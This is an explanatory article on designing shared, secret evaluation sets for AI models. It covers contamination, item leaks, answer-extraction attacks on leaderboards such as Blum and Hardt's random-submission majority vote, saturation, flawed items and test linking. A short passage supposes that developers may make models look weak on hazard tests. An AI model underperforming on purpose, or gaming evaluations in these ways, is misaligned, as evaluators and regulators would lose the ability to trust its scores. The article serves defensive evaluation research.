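# Incentive-compatible designs for sustaining shared held-out evaluation sets for AI

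## What a shared held-out test set is and who can undermine it

A held-out evaluation set is a collection of test items hidden from the developers of AI models, so that a model's score reflects its ability and not its memory of the answers. An item is one question or task together with its answer or scoring rule. Companies train large language models on much of the public internet, so published tests tend to end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Secrecy is the obvious remedy, but it requires everyone else to trust that whoever wrote the items did the work properly and didn't reveal them.

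Several organisations can share that work by pooling their items in an evaluation commons, a held-out set that many parties supply and use under shared rules. The set is useful only while its items stay secret, correct, representative and new, and the parties who supply it are the ones best placed to spoil it. An incentive-compatible design is a set of rules (payments, penalties, checks, technical locks) under which each participant does best by acting honestly, given stated assumptions about the others.

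### Why tests stay secret, and why anyone would pool them

A developer who knows exactly which tasks count toward a score gains nothing from improving on any other task. Truong and Koyejo (2025) prove this for a fixed, published test in *AI Measurement Science*. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, would keep only part of a benchmark secret. They would hide its content (questions, answer keys, scoring rules) and publish its design (what the test is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does), roughly as the makers of the American SAT exam do. But running a test on an AI model makes it less secret in a way that giving an exam to students does not. Students forget most of the exam, while a model that runs on its developer's servers has to receive the full text of every item, which the developer can log.

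The stakes are higher for safety tests. In October 2024, the nonprofit Partnership on AI held a joint workshop with MLCommons, the consortium that makes the AILuminate safety benchmark. According to Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice*, participants wanted part of each test set held back, because a model over-trained on a public safety test may look safe without being robust. The test items can also be dangerous. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, among other things, how well models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan, a testing company, says it keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. But a question hard enough to show whether a model can help a weapon-maker could plausibly help the weapon-maker directly if the correct answer came with it.

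Truong and Koyejo list reputation, funding and regulatory standing as incentives for developers to optimise for the test itself. Governments are moving into this kind of testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had settled a framework for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced American models. A voluntary test need not decide whether a model is released. But where a regulator or a company's own policy sets a pass mark, release depends on the score, and seeing the items in advance becomes worth a great deal of money.

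*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that sharing evaluations saves laboratories from repeating each other's work and raises the minimum standard of safety across the industry. It cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal tests on the other's public models. Another argument for sharing is that a single private test-maker is hard to trust, because it alone decides what goes in the test, who may take it and how to score it, and outsiders have little means of checking. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persisted about how independent those evaluators are.

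Organisations have mostly not shared the test items themselves. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of public institutes from ten jurisdictions that has agreed on common guidance rather than a common question bank. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google DeepMind announced a trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. The most complete design for a shared test set is PeerBench, a prototype modelled on proctored exams that Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present in *Benchmarking is Broken*. Its members write secret tests, run them on models, review one another's work and retire the items after each round. Wohnig and colleagues say that training on the secret items is infeasible "if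 the validator behaves honestly", where a validator is a member who writes and runs tests. Ensuring that honesty is most of the difficulty, and they call for further work on mechanism design to support it.

### Four roles, and what each can hide

Roger Myerson, in a lecture published by the Nobel Prize (2018), summarized the economics of incentives by saying that people do not share private information or put in hidden effort unless they have a reason to. Both problems arise with shared held-out test sets.

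The contributor supplies items, labels or reviews. It may want payment, credit, a say in what the test measures, or access to the pooled results. Some contributors just want the testing done well. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia meeting on openness, cites research on blood donation to warn that many donors act on moral values and that offering money can reduce participation. A contributor can hide how much work it did, where its items came from, who else has seen them, and whether it has ties to a company whose model is being tested.

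A curator selects the items, runs the test and publishes the scores. Curators want wide adoption and a reputation for neutrality, and commercial ones also want clients. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, also sells training data to developers, so its test items and its clients' training data may share patterns. Outsiders cannot easily detect such an overlap, and they cannot see which items the curator rejected. Selection can bias results even without bad intent. Wohnig and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set whose organisers kept only items that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model of equal ability.

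Developers, whose models are tested, want good scores to show customers, investors and regulators. They can hide what went into the training data, what they logged during earlier tests, and how many versions they tried before publishing the best one. On a hazard test, a low score is often the desirable one, so a developer may have reason to make a model look weak or reliably unhelpful on the scored prompts. A developer may also be a contributor to the test set, in which case it already has some of the answers.

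The users of scores are regulators, buyers, journalists and researchers. They want scores that predict how a model will behave in use. They have the least opportunity to cheat, but they too withhold information. A user can understate how much it values the test so that others pay for it, and a regulator may keep its pass mark secret, sometimes for good reason.

### Five contributors and a thousand items

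A small example makes the damage measurable. Five organisations supply 200 items each. Model A truly passes 80% of such items and model B truly passes 83%. For one model with pass rate p, the variance of the average over n items is p(1 − p)/n. If the two models' results are independent, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap between them is

√(0.80 × 0.20/1000 + 0.83 × 0.17/1000) ≈ 0.017,

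or about 1.7 percentage points. The true gap of 3 points is only 1.7 standard errors wide, short of the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally ask for. If the five organisations drew a fresh honest pool again and again, only about four pools in ten would show a statistically significant difference. Truong and Koyejo give a rule of thumb for the number of items k that separates two models at 95% confidence: k ≥ 4σ²/Δ², where σ² is the variance per item and Δ is the gap. With both models' variances added together, it comes to about 1,340 items, so the pool would need two more contributors of the same size. Halving the gap would quadruple the requirement.

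The independence assumption is somewhat pessimistic. Models normally answer the same items and tend to fail the same hard ones, which reduces the error. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it falls to about 1.2 points. The numbers are still a decent argument for pooling, since one organisation working alone with its 200 items would face an error of 3.9 points, larger than the gap it hoped to detect.

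They also leave little room for misconduct, which can take six forms:

- Not contributing: using the scores while supplying few items or none.
- Careless labelling: attaching answers that nobody has properly checked.
- Copying: resubmitting someone else's items, perhaps reworded.
- Fabrication: inventing items, labels or reviews without doing the work behind them.
- Leaking: letting a developer see the items, for money or by negligence. If the contributor is itself a developer, passing a file to the training team is enough.
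- Favouring a model: choosing, wording or grading items so that a particular model does well.

Suppose one of the five organisations does one of these things and the other four stay honest. The expected scores, in per cent, and the lead and its standard error, in points, would be:

| The fifth contributor | Model A | Model B | B's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is honest | 80.0 | 83.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
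| supplies nothing | 80.0 | 83.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| gets a quarter of its answer keys wrong | 76.0 | 78.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| copies another contributor's 200 items | 80.0 | 83.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| fabricates yes-or-no items with coin-flip answers | 74.0 | 76.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| leaks its items to A's developer, and A learns them all | 84.0 | 83.0 | −1.0 | 1.6 |
| picks items on which A scores 90% and B 73% | 82.0 | 81.0 | −1.0 | 1.7 |

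These figures come from arithmetic rather than an experiment, and the row for wrong answer keys assumes that neither model matches a wrong key. Copying does more harm than staying away, because the duplicated items count twice and add no new information. Careless labelling barely affects the ranking but lowers both scores by about four points, which would matter a good deal if the pass mark were 80%. Leaking and favouring are the serious cases, because one contributor in five doing either is enough to put the weaker model ahead.

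### What it means for honesty to pay

The vocabulary for rules that reward honesty comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) recounts that Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns those messages into an outcome. In a test pool, the messages would be items, labels and reviews, and the outcome would be published scores and payments. This application extends the theory, which economists built for auctions, trade and public works.

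Let U(r; t, s) be a participant's payoff, after all payments, when it privately knows t, reports r, and the others report s. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* gives the two standard strengths of incentive compatibility, which in this notation are as follows.

A design is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if telling the truth is at least as good as any lie, whatever the others do, that is, if U(t; t, s) ≥ U(r; t, s) for every t, r and s. The classic example is the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who bids below their true value may lose the auction but can never lower the price they pay. A curator could run this auction in reverse to buy one set of items, choosing the supplier with the lowest asking price but paying it the second-lowest. Each supplier would then do best to ask for its true cost.

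Bayesian Nash incentive compatibility is weaker. It requires only that E[U(t; t, S)] ≥ E[U(r; t, S)], where S stands for the others' truthful reports and the average is taken over the participant's beliefs about them. Honesty is therefore the best choice only on average, and only if the others are honest too. For example, a reviewer might earn a fee whenever a second reviewer reaches the same verdict on an item, which is the basic idea behind peer prediction. The reviewer should report honestly if it expects the other to read the item and reach the same verdict. But it does equally well, with less effort, if both approve everything unread. The Academy's survey describes this as a general hazard: a mechanism with one good equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) may also have bad ones.

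Two more conditions are individual rationality and budget balance. Individual rationality, or the participation constraint, means that joining leaves nobody worse off, either in every case or, in a weaker version, on average. An organisation that spends $20,000 writing its 200 items and gets back fees and useful scores worth $15,000 will stay out. Strong budget balance means that the payments sum to zero, as when five members each pay in $10,000 and the curator hands out exactly $50,000 in rewards. Weak budget balance allows a surplus but no deficit.

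Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that, in general, no mechanism can always choose the best outcome, make truth-telling a dominant strategy and balance its budget exactly. The budget can balance under the weaker Bayesian condition, which requires only that truth-telling be each participant's best choice on average when the others are truthful. But the best-known mechanism of this kind leaves some participants worse off than if they had stayed out, and the Academy concludes that it works only where participation is compulsory. An evaluation commons made up of volunteers cannot compel anyone to take part, so it will probably need outside money or have to accept a pool of items that falls short of the ideal.

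The theory fits test items imperfectly in two other ways. First, *Mechanism Design* covers only private information about a participant's own preferences and excludes cases like the seller who knows that a painting is a forgery. A contributor with copied items resembles that seller because it hides what the items are worth to everyone else. The reverse auction would reveal what the items cost to write but not whether they are any good. Second, the definitions protect only against a participant who cheats alone, while a leak to a developer involves two parties.

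## How a hidden test set loses its validity

A leak to a developer is the most obvious way a hidden test set can stop measuring ability, but a set can also lose validity while its items stay secret. Developers can learn about it from their scores, models can become too good for it, and some items may have been wrong from the start. Each problem leaves different traces and needs a different fix.

### Items in the training data

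The clearest recent case of contamination is a public test, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 coding problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 but has since stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons explained in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three others (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem over 15 turns. For at least some problems, all three reproduced the original human fix or the exact wording of the task. In one example, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number.

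Recall of this kind proves that a model has seen an item but doesn't measure how much the exposure raised its score. To measure that, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, built a second version of a test that was already public. They took the Misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, which asks about things people commonly get wrong, and wrote matching questions without any help from language models. They then checked that the two versions were interchangeable. A trained classifier distinguished old questions from new ones with 53.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. People shown two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Three models trained before TruthfulQA existed scored about the same on both versions.

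Twenty later models were then tested on both the public and the new questions, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public ones. GPT-4's gap was 11 points. The main weakness is the check that the two sets were equally difficult, because the margin of error for two of the three old models was seven or eight points. The new questions could therefore be a few points harder, which would explain some of the smaller gaps but hardly the largest. Haimes and colleagues suggest that test-makers avoid this problem by withholding part of the data from the start and comparing scores on the two parts. An evaluation commons could do this with every batch it retires. If the curator chooses at random which items to publish, it doesn't need to prove that the two parts are equally difficult.

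How much a leaked test inflates scores depends on how many copies of it are in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer and rose sharply with about 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions rather than learned mathematics.

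This is mildly reassuring about accidents, since a file that slips into the training data once adds little contamination. But the largest model had only 344 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger models would be affected more. Larger models may also learn things from a leaked item that still help them when it is reworded. The predictability of the solutions was a more sensitive measure than the score. For most of the models, a single copy made the solutions more predictable than any amount of clean training would have, according to the fitted trend.

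Secret test items are most likely to enter training data when the test is run, because the developer can log the prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts and no-logging promises can fail by accident. They propose running the test inside sealed hardware.

### Learning the answers from the scores

A developer who never sees the items and learns only its model's score can still exploit a hidden test set. The simplest way is to test many versions and publish the best. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, before publishing the top scorer. On a hidden set of 1,000 items, 27 equally good models that each truly pass 80% would have a best score of about 82.5%, if their results were independent. That 2.5-point gain is nearly as large as the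 three-point gap between models A and B in the earlier example.

A more determined developer can extract the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, discards those that score below 50%, and answers each item by a majority vote of the rest. Each remaining set agrees with the hidden key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k submissions and n items, the final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), at least while k is well below n. On 1,000 items, a calculation along these lines gives about 60% after 200 submissions and 71% after 1,000, even though the attacker has no ability and would still score 50% on fresh items.

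Statisticians call it adaptive reuse when someone chooses a model by looking at earlier scores from the same test items. The usual formula for the error of a score assumes that nobody has done this, so it does not apply to the chosen model's score. The main defence is to reveal less information about the scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a "reusable holdout" for an analyst who can study a training set freely but can consult the hidden set only through an algorithm. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a model's accuracy, the algorithm works as follows:

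1. It computes the average on the training set and on the hidden set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, blurred with a little random noise, it returns the training-set average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden-set average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

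With probability at least 1 − β, all m answers lie within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that the number of hidden items is at least of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

Since m appears only inside logarithms, the analyst can ask an enormous number of questions. The number of items needed depends mainly on B, the number of times the analyst is allowed to be caught overfitting. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger of overfitting on data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels. Reusing the hidden set in the ordinary way gave an estimated accuracy of 63% for a classifier whose true accuracy was 50%. Their algorithm eliminated this overestimate.

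The theorem holds for any source of a first estimate, so a commons, which has no training set in this sense, could use a developer's own forecast of its score. The curator would only need to confirm the forecast. A developer that forecasts well would learn almost nothing about the items and use none of the budget.

Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, is simpler and suits a public ranking:

1. The curator computes the new model's error rate on the hidden items.
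2. If it beats the best published error rate by more than a fixed step η, the curator publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise the curator publishes the old best again.

The Ladder publishes a new best score only when a submission lowers the record error rate by at least η. This can happen only about 1/η times, so the leaderboard's whole history can be encoded in a few bits and can reveal little of the answer key. With k submissions, n test examples and a suitable η, the published best differs from the true best by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by the order of √(k/n), and no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n). The drawback is that a developer who falls short of the record learns nothing else about its model. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning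 competition platform, a version of the Ladder that sets the required improvement automatically produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

These guarantees are loose at the sizes a commons is likely to have. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) proves a bound for a stricter version of the Ladder that reveals only whether each model beat the record. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and seven improvements, the last score is accurate to within 4.7 points. The same formula gives 10.5 points for 1,000 items. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a vulnerability in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts that one participant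 controls.

A newer objection matters more for safety tests, which usually report several categories of harm separately. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that the Ladder's protection weakens when users can weight the categories as they like, because many more submissions can then be "best" at something. Once the number of categories reaches the order of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k instead of log k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with submissions that sent each prompt at random to one of two models. The attacker falsely took first place in 95% of trials when the leaderboard revealed category scores for any submission that no earlier one had equalled or beaten in every category, and in 49% when it revealed only new records in the overall score.

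In practice, reusing test sets has done much less damage than it could. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation (2025)* describes two findings from 2019. Image-recognition models ranked almost the same on new data as on a test that had been reused for years, and public rankings on Kaggle predicted the private ones well. Bertran and colleagues found the same with AI agents doing the research. Across eight datasets, agents that learned only whether they had beaten the record did as well as agents that saw full scores. The agents overfitted badly only when they could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs.

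There are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets (2020)* describes a particle-physics contest in which a team that openly tuned its model to the public leaderboard fell from first place there to eighth on the final leaderboard. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging (2026)* reports that the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

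Most of the reassuring evidence about adaptive reuse comes from people who were trying to build good models and had little to gain from a false score. Allouah and Duchi's attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, so a curator can prevent them by limiting submissions. Adaptive reuse is probably the most manageable threat to a shared test set, as long as the curator limits the number of runs and knows who is behind each account.

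### Saturation

A test also stops being useful when the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this in 60 text benchmarks. For each they took the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, divided the gap by its standard error to get R, and computed an index

S = exp(−R²),

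which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise test-makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison between public and private benchmarks could easily miss a real difference. The index also gives higher saturation scores than readers might expect, because it computes the standard error using the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the best and fifth-best models scored 83% and 80% on 1,000 items, the index would be 0.91, or "very high" saturation. With the real number of items, it would be 0.05. Akhtar and colleagues found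 that this choice barely changes the order of the benchmarks, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category. The finding that older and smaller benchmarks are more saturated is therefore much more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

Still, the advice about secrecy holds without survey evidence, because secrecy stops models from memorising items but can't stop them from getting better at the task. In the earlier example, model A passes 80% of items, so its odds of passing are 4 to 1, and model B's odds are 1.22 times as good. If both improve until A passes 98%, and B keeps the same advantage in odds, B passes 98.4%. The gap shrinks from three points to about a third of a point without any leak, and by the same rule of thumb, the number of items needed to separate the models rises from 1,340 to about 11,300. Developers can speed this up by practising on similar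 tasks, which they can do as soon as they know what kind of task the test contains.

Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can be good news if it means that models have mastered the task. For a safety test with a fixed pass mark, saturation may be what the regulator wanted. A commons has to keep finding harder items only if it needs to rank the leading models.

### Items that are wrong or unrepresentative

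In the same analysis of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the set, although three experts had checked every problem before release.

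OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review with a human check marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers marked 249. Yet the best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, that model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Others had requirements that a model could meet by a lucky guess or by remembering the original fix. Broken tasks therefore increase the advantage from contamination, because a model that has seen the answer can meet requirements that other models have no way of knowing about.

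A secret test set is harder to correct than a public one because fewer people can look for mistakes. The curator can use model results to find some suspect items. If strong models fail an item that weak models pass, its answer key may be wrong, or the weak models may have been trained on it.

A test set can also be a biased sample even if every item in it is correct. TruthfulQA leaves out many candidate questions because a version of GPT-3 answered them correctly. Haimes and colleagues found that models of the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the questions that had not gone through this filter. They could not rebuild the filtered part because the model used for filtering was no longer available. A curator who keeps some unfiltered items can check for this bias by comparing how different families of models do on filtered and unfiltered items.

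### Keeping scores comparable when items change

Leaked, worn-out and faulty items all have to go, and how fast to replace them is a separate choice. But a score on the new items means little next to a score on the old ones if the new items are harder. Exam boards deal with this by keeping some items, called anchors, in both versions of a test. They often combine anchors with item response theory, a family of statistical models that separates the ability of whoever takes the test from the difficulty of the items. The simplest member, the Rasch model, gives a model of ability θ the following chance of passing an item of difficulty b:

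P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

The log-odds that a model passes an item are θ − b, where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Because the odds depend only on this difference, the curator can set the difficulty of one group of items to zero and measure all other difficulties and abilities relative to it.

Suppose a commons replaces 800 of its 1,000 items and keeps 200 as anchors. Model A took the old version and passed 80% of the anchors and 80% of the rest. A new model, C, takes the new version and passes 84% of the anchors and 74% of the new items, or 76% overall. The raw scores suggest that C is worse than A. To link them, the curator sets the anchors' difficulty to zero (assuming for simplicity that they are all equally hard) and calculates:

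- A's ability: ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39.
- C's ability: ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66.
- The new items' difficulty: 1.66 − ln(0.74/0.26) = 0.61.

The new items are harder, and A would have passed about 68% of them. C scores 84% on the old scale, four points higher than A.

The accuracy of the link depends on the anchors. C's lead on 200 anchors has a standard error of 3.8 points, about as large as the lead, so a real commons would benefit from more anchors or more models that have taken both versions. The Rasch model also assumes that an item is equally difficult for every model of the same ability. A contributor who picks items to suit one model breaks that assumption.

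Leaked anchors inflate the scores of later models, even those not trained on them. Suppose C is no better than A, but its developer trained it on 40 of the 200 anchors. C now passes 84% of the anchors and 68% of the new items. These results look the same as those of a better model facing harder items, so the calculation sets the new items' difficulty at 0.88 instead of 0.61. This inflates C's score to 84%, along with the score of every uncontaminated model of the same ability that the curator later scores on the new items alone.

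The curator can catch the error by running A on the new items, which exam boards can rarely do with last year's students. It would pass 68% of them, whereas a difficulty of 0.88 predicts 62%, and 800 items are enough to detect that gap. This works only while A is available in its original form, and the run reveals the new items to A's developer unless it is sealed.

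## How much of the test to reveal and how fast to replace it

Each time a model takes the test, its developer may see some of the items, and each replacement item takes work from a contributor. A curator must therefore decide how many items to use in a round and how quickly to change what the test covers. Developers will respond to both choices. Even a developer that never trains on a leaked item can learn what kinds of tasks the test contains and neglect everything else.

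### Why a hidden sample rewards more than a published list

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, model this as a game between an evaluator and one developer. A task in their model is anything that produces a score, from a single item to a whole benchmark. Each task f in the universe F of all tasks has a weight μ(f), its share of what matters to society, and the weights sum to 1. If f(θ) is the score of model θ on task f, the model's value to society is

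u(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ).

The evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The game then runs as follows:

1. The evaluator announces a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks.
2. The developer decides what model to build.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score, which is the developer's entire payoff.

If the evaluation method is a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing from doing well on tasks outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that this can leave society worse off. In their proof, they add one important task that is not on the list and on which a different model does best.

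Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden set. The developer does best to maximise its average score over possible tasks, weighting each by π(f), the probability it assigns to that task being drawn. Suppose a commons owns only English-language safety tasks, but the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the task will be in another language. The developer then gives other languages 30% of the weight in training, whereas it would give them none if the commons published its task list. The commons gets this benefit without owning any such tasks because the developer's training depends only on what it believes the set contains.

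The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4B × TV(μ, π),

where B is the largest difference between any two models on one task, and TV (total variation distance) is half the sum of |μ(f) − π(f)| over all tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1 and B is 1, the loss can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 0.25.

Economists had already found that hiding how performance will be judged can help. Truong and colleagues' other paper, on public and private benchmarks, describes a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer randomises the weights on different performance measures. This can beat every transparent scheme if workers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the employer does. *Strategic Evaluation* doesn't require the developer to dislike risk, but it does require the developer to have a broad belief about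 what the test contains.

A commons may struggle to keep that belief broad. A developer that contributes items knows what those look like, and it can guess at the rest from who the other members are. Keeping the belief broad is also in some tension with the advice to publish a test's design and hide only its content. If the design document mentions only English, every developer learns that other languages don't count. The curator can publish a design that covers everything it wants to measure, including areas where it has few items so far, but it must eventually fill those areas or users will stop believing the design.

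### What each round gives away

A score based on one task is far too noisy to publish. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a much larger set, the variance of the average score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance per task. For model A in the earlier example, σ² is 0.16, so one task gives a standard error of 40 points and 100 tasks give a standard error of 4 points.

More tasks also teach the developer more. Truong and colleagues assume that it starts with society's weights as its belief, sees the k tasks after each round and updates. Each observation pulls its belief towards the evaluator's narrower set. After t rounds it has seen m = kt tasks, and the misalignment (the social value lost because the developer trains for its updated belief) is at most

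4B × m/(m + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks in the universe. With 400 tasks and B = 1, this bound reaches 1, a total loss, within five rounds of 32 tasks or 45 rounds of three.

Writing new items of the same kind does not stop this, because the developer is learning the mix of tasks. Chatbot Arena offers some evidence, since its users write new prompts every day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but the experiment doesn't depend on how the site treats its competitors.

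The remedy in *Strategic Evaluation* is to change the mix itself. In each round the evaluator finds an under-represented area, with larger gaps more likely to come to light, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight towards it. Users' reports of failures can reveal such gaps, as can reviews of coverage. The expected misalignment is then at most the smaller of

m/(m + |F|) and (1 − ρ)^t √(D₀/2) + ε.

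The first expression measures how much the developer has learned. Its m now levels off at k/ρ because old observations go out of date. The second measures how wrong the test still is. D₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the test's original mix was from society's weights, and ε is the error that remains because each correction is random and local. At ρ = 0.1, the original bias halves about every seven rounds. A curator who replaces every leaked item with a lookalike has a ρ of zero, no matter how quickly they replace them.

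Correction may be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. Their model has a single evaluator. A commons could plausibly do better, since contributors from different countries and industries will notice different gaps.

### The best number of tasks per round

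To choose k, Truong and colleagues add the variance to the long-run value of the first expression:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k).

If ρ|F| is greater than σ², the loss is smallest at

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and model A's σ of 0.4, this is 0.4 × 40/(√40 − 0.4) ≈ 2.7, or three tasks per round.

| Tasks per round | Standard error (points) | Variance | Worst-case misalignment | Total loss |
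|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.160 | 0.024 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.016 | 0.200 | 0.216 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.002 | 0.714 | 0.716 |

No curator would publish a score with a standard error of 23 points. The formula gives this result because it weights variance and misalignment equally, even though variance is in squared units. A standard error of 10 points is a variance of 0.01, which counts the same as one point of misalignment. The formula also uses worst-case misalignment. Variance would need about 128 times as much weight to justify 100 tasks per round. However, the formula omits the factor 4B from the earlier bound, and restoring it with B = 1 would lower the best k to 1.3.

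The formula is more useful for seeing how the best k changes than for calculating its exact value. When ρ|F| is large, the best k is roughly σ√(ρ|F|), so a commons that corrects its mix four times as fast, or draws on a universe four times as large, can show about twice as many tasks. If ρ|F| is below σ², the loss falls with every added task, so a curator that never intends to update its test might as well use all of it.

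Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They fitted eight underlying skills to the answers of 48 AI models on 13,542 items and built a universe of 400 tasks. The evaluator started with 90 of these tasks, which drew on only four of the skills, and a simulated developer divided a fixed capacity among all eight. Without correction, misalignment grew steadily over 200 rounds, and faster with a larger k. With correction, it rose and then fell.

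Misalignment has the shape the theory predicts but is much smaller. It stayed below about 0.006 even with 32 tasks per round, while the formula's worst case at ρ = 0.1 is 0.44. Scaling the misalignment term down to match would raise the best k in the example from 3 to about 48. The formula also missed the best k in the simulation, giving 9.7 instead of 3 at a correction rate of 0.01, and 11.5 instead of 34 at 0.1. Truong and colleagues reply that at the higher rate a wide range of k does almost equally well. But those runs set σ to √2, and scores between 0 and 1 can't have a σ above 0.5.

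The simulated developer also behaves exactly as the theory assumes, so the simulation is weak evidence of how real developers behave. A curator would do better to choose k based on the precision it needs (about 1,340 items to separate models A and B) and focus on correcting the mix and limiting what developers see.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Evaluators can instead assume that developers will find out what the test covers, and try to remove the advantage this gives them. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study "tune-before-test", in which the evaluator trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. A developer then gains little by training its model for the test in advance, because its rivals' models get such training too.

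Chen and colleagues assume that each developer has a model of fixed ability, can pay for extra training aimed at the benchmark, and is rewarded only for its rank. They prove that, if developers don't randomise, the only possible equilibrium is one where nobody pays for such training. In any such equilibrium, ranks follow ability. The weakest model stays last whatever its developer spends, so its developer spends nothing. The developer one place up then doesn't need to spend anything to stay ahead, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the top.

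This equilibrium exists only if, for every rank r below the first,

c(e_r) ≥ R_{r−1} − R_r,

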